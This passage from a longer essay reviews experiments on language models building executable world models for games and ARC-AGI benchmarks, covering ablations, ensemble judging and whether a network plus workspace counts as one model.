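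Connect four and generalised tic-tac-toe are better evidence. In those games Gemini nearly always made legal moves and still lost most of its matches. A planner using the real rules had no clear advantage over one using the written rules, so the written rules were as good as the real ones. But the player that beat Gemini had both a model and 1,000 simulations per move. A third player, in which Gemini chose its own moves but could run the program, would help show how much each contributed.

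### The rule nobody mentioned

In those experiments, the network was given a description of the rules and had to translate it into code. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, tested what happens when the description leaves out a rule. He first repeated the connect four comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, and the planner won 29 games to 1. He then added a tiebreak to a small board game, based on the pieces each side has left when the game reaches its move limit. The tiebreak decides 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent players.

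A model without the tiebreak can pass every test that comes from random play. If each random game triggers a rule with probability *r*, the chance that *N* games all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. With *r* at 0.025, that chance is 60% for 20 games and 8% for 100. Aguilar Martín multiplies this chance by how much worse a player does without the rule. He measured this with a hand-made player that lacked the tiebreak, which won 40.4% of its games (counting draws as half), compared with 49.5% for a player with the full rules. The hand-made player did worse even though its model was right about at least 98% of the positions it considered.

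The GPT-5.4 models failed to work out the missing rule even when given more examples, including ones chosen to show it in action. Aguilar Martín concludes that they were translating rules, not inferring them. If that held generally, a network that writes models would depend on someone else to supply the formulation. But the networks he tested could only read the examples they were given, whereas a player who suspects a hidden rule can set up a position to test it.

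### The same agent with four kinds of model

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without stated rules, so the player has to run such experiments. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, both models scored below 0.5%. They often noticed what an action had just done but failed to turn it into a general rule, or mistook the game for another one they knew. Writing down a model of the game and testing it ought to help with both problems.

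*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent in which GPT-5.5 wrote a Python model of each game, checked it against all earlier observations, simplified it and used it to plan. The agent scored 58% on the 25 public games. We can't compare this with the scores below 0.5%, because those came from different games and this agent also had files and a programming environment.

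*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four versions of a simpler agent on the same public games to find out which part of the design mattered. The first version had to keep a description of the game in words. The second also had to maintain a Python model and planner. The third added regular prompts to simplify them, and the fourth added templates and programs for checking that the model reproduced every recorded screen exactly. Agents score well by finishing levels in few actions relative to people playing for the first time.

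| Network and reasoning effort | Words only | Python model | With simplifying | With simplifying and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a Python model and nothing else helped in one of the four settings. The full version scored highest in all four, beating the words-only version by 2 to 13 points, but it also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computing by Rodionov's measure, so some of its lead may come from the extra computing. Using a stronger network that reasoned for longer made a bigger difference, raising the average of the four versions from 34 in the top row to 73 in the bottom row.

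The smallest leads could also be due to luck, because each version played each game only once. In one game, the full version with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort got stuck on a wrong idea and scored 4.8, while the version without checking scored 100. If the full version had also scored 100, its average would have been nearly four points higher, which is more than its lead over the words-only version.

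Rodionov later repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol and an updated agent. At maximum effort, the words-only and full versions both finished all 183 levels, scoring 96.0 and 98.8 respectively. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games became public, so their training data may have included the games.

This experiment is the closest thing to a controlled test of model-building, but it tests whether requiring a particular form of model helps, not whether building a model does. A description of a game in words is also a model, and the words-only agent could still write short Python scripts at any time. For the strongest networks, requiring a particular form seems to matter little, perhaps because they already build models when they need them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra represented the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand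 to track the game and plan moves.

### The race on ARC-AGI-2

On 3 February 2026, a system by the independent researcher Johan Land took the lead on ARC-AGI-2 with a verified score of 72.9%, far ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2%. It might look like a victory for combining models. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes how it works:

1. Three networks (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5) produce up to 29 candidate answers. Eight come from reasoning about the grids as text, ten from looking at them as pictures, and eleven from writing programs. If the early candidates agree, the system skips the rest.
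2. Three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the candidates with their full reasoning and ranks the best two. A judge can also propose a new answer by combining parts of several candidates.
3. A judge's first choice gets two points and the second choice one. The two answers with the most points become the system's two permitted guesses.

The networks work on their candidates separately. Land found that giving a network hints from an earlier attempt made the candidates too alike, although he didn't test this in a controlled experiment.

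His records from the public puzzles show where the score came from. Of the 167 grids to fill in, 144 had at least one correct candidate. Taking the two most common answers would have solved 120. The judges solved seven more by recognising a correct answer that most candidates had missed, and one more by combining parts of wrong answers, which they tried 17 times, for a total of 128. So the system mostly chose between complete answers and, like Yadlowsky and colleagues' transformer, was much better at choosing than at combining.

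Presenting puzzles in different ways seems to have helped. Among the 130 grids for which the system produced all 29 candidates, seven had a correct answer only from programs, six only from pictures and two only from text. Some of this is probably luck, since any ten attempts will sometimes succeed where another ten fail. Land didn't test the whole system with any of the three forms removed, because each full run cost about $2,400.

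Later that month, Google announced in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* that this mode of its model had scored 84.6%. The two scores don't prove that a single product from one company beats an elaborate combination, because they don't isolate that difference. Land had submitted his system in December 2025, with the networks available then. The verified test ran with tool calls switched off, so his program-writing networks couldn't run and correct their code. Deep Think is newer, and we can't tell from its score alone whether it follows one line of reasoning or compares many.

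The comparison with GPT-5.2 is also confounded. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, while Land's system cost $38.99 per puzzle, partly because of failed requests. A proper control would run GPT-5.2 alone with the same budget and judges, making many attempts in one form.

### Is it still one model?

A network that writes programs, runs them and keeps notes doesn't fit neatly into the argument about "one model". Let θ be the network's parameters, *x* what it sees at a given moment, and *w* its workspace, meaning its notes, files and programs. At each step the system computes

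(action, new w) = F_θ(x, w).

The parameters θ stay the same, so in Chollet's terms the curve is fixed. But *w* changes, so the response to the same *x* can change too.

We can reasonably call Rodionov's system one model, because a single coding agent writes both the world model and the planner, runs them and decides when to revise them. Nobody gave it the rules of any game. Its ability to do this came from optimising one network, though people also supplied Python, the prompts and, in the full version, the checking programs.

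We could just as reasonably say that the system contains many models. While it plays, it has a program with variables for that game, a planner that uses the program, and a written description that may be inconsistent with both. Each can be wrong independently, and the agent can repair one without changing the others. Deleting the workspace would leave θ intact, but the system would lose much of what it had learned about the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a system's performance can depend on what it retains. GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long records, with no change to the network. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same test differed for a similar reason.

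Which answer we prefer depends on what we want to explain. These systems suggest that optimising one network can produce the ability to build models, but an explanation of how a system plays a new game has to include the models it built. Similarly, when someone solves a problem on paper, we can credit the brain alone or the brain together with the page.

We still need to separate the network's contribution from people's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a useful rule from Chollet, who accepts general settings open to every user but not software built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. Such software may already contain part of the problem formulation, whereas a network given a blank notebook has to decide for itself what to write. By that standard, people deserve more of the credit for Rodionov's full version than for the words-only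 version, because the full version's templates included a part for redrawing the game's 64 × 64 screen.

The workspace also determines how long the new models last. Rodionov cleared it after every game to keep the comparison fair, and Land's system starts each puzzle from nothing too, so both systems discard the specialised models they build. A person who had worked out 24 of the games would probably start the last one with some idea of what to try. SOAR does carry something over, because it trains its network on the searches it has already done.
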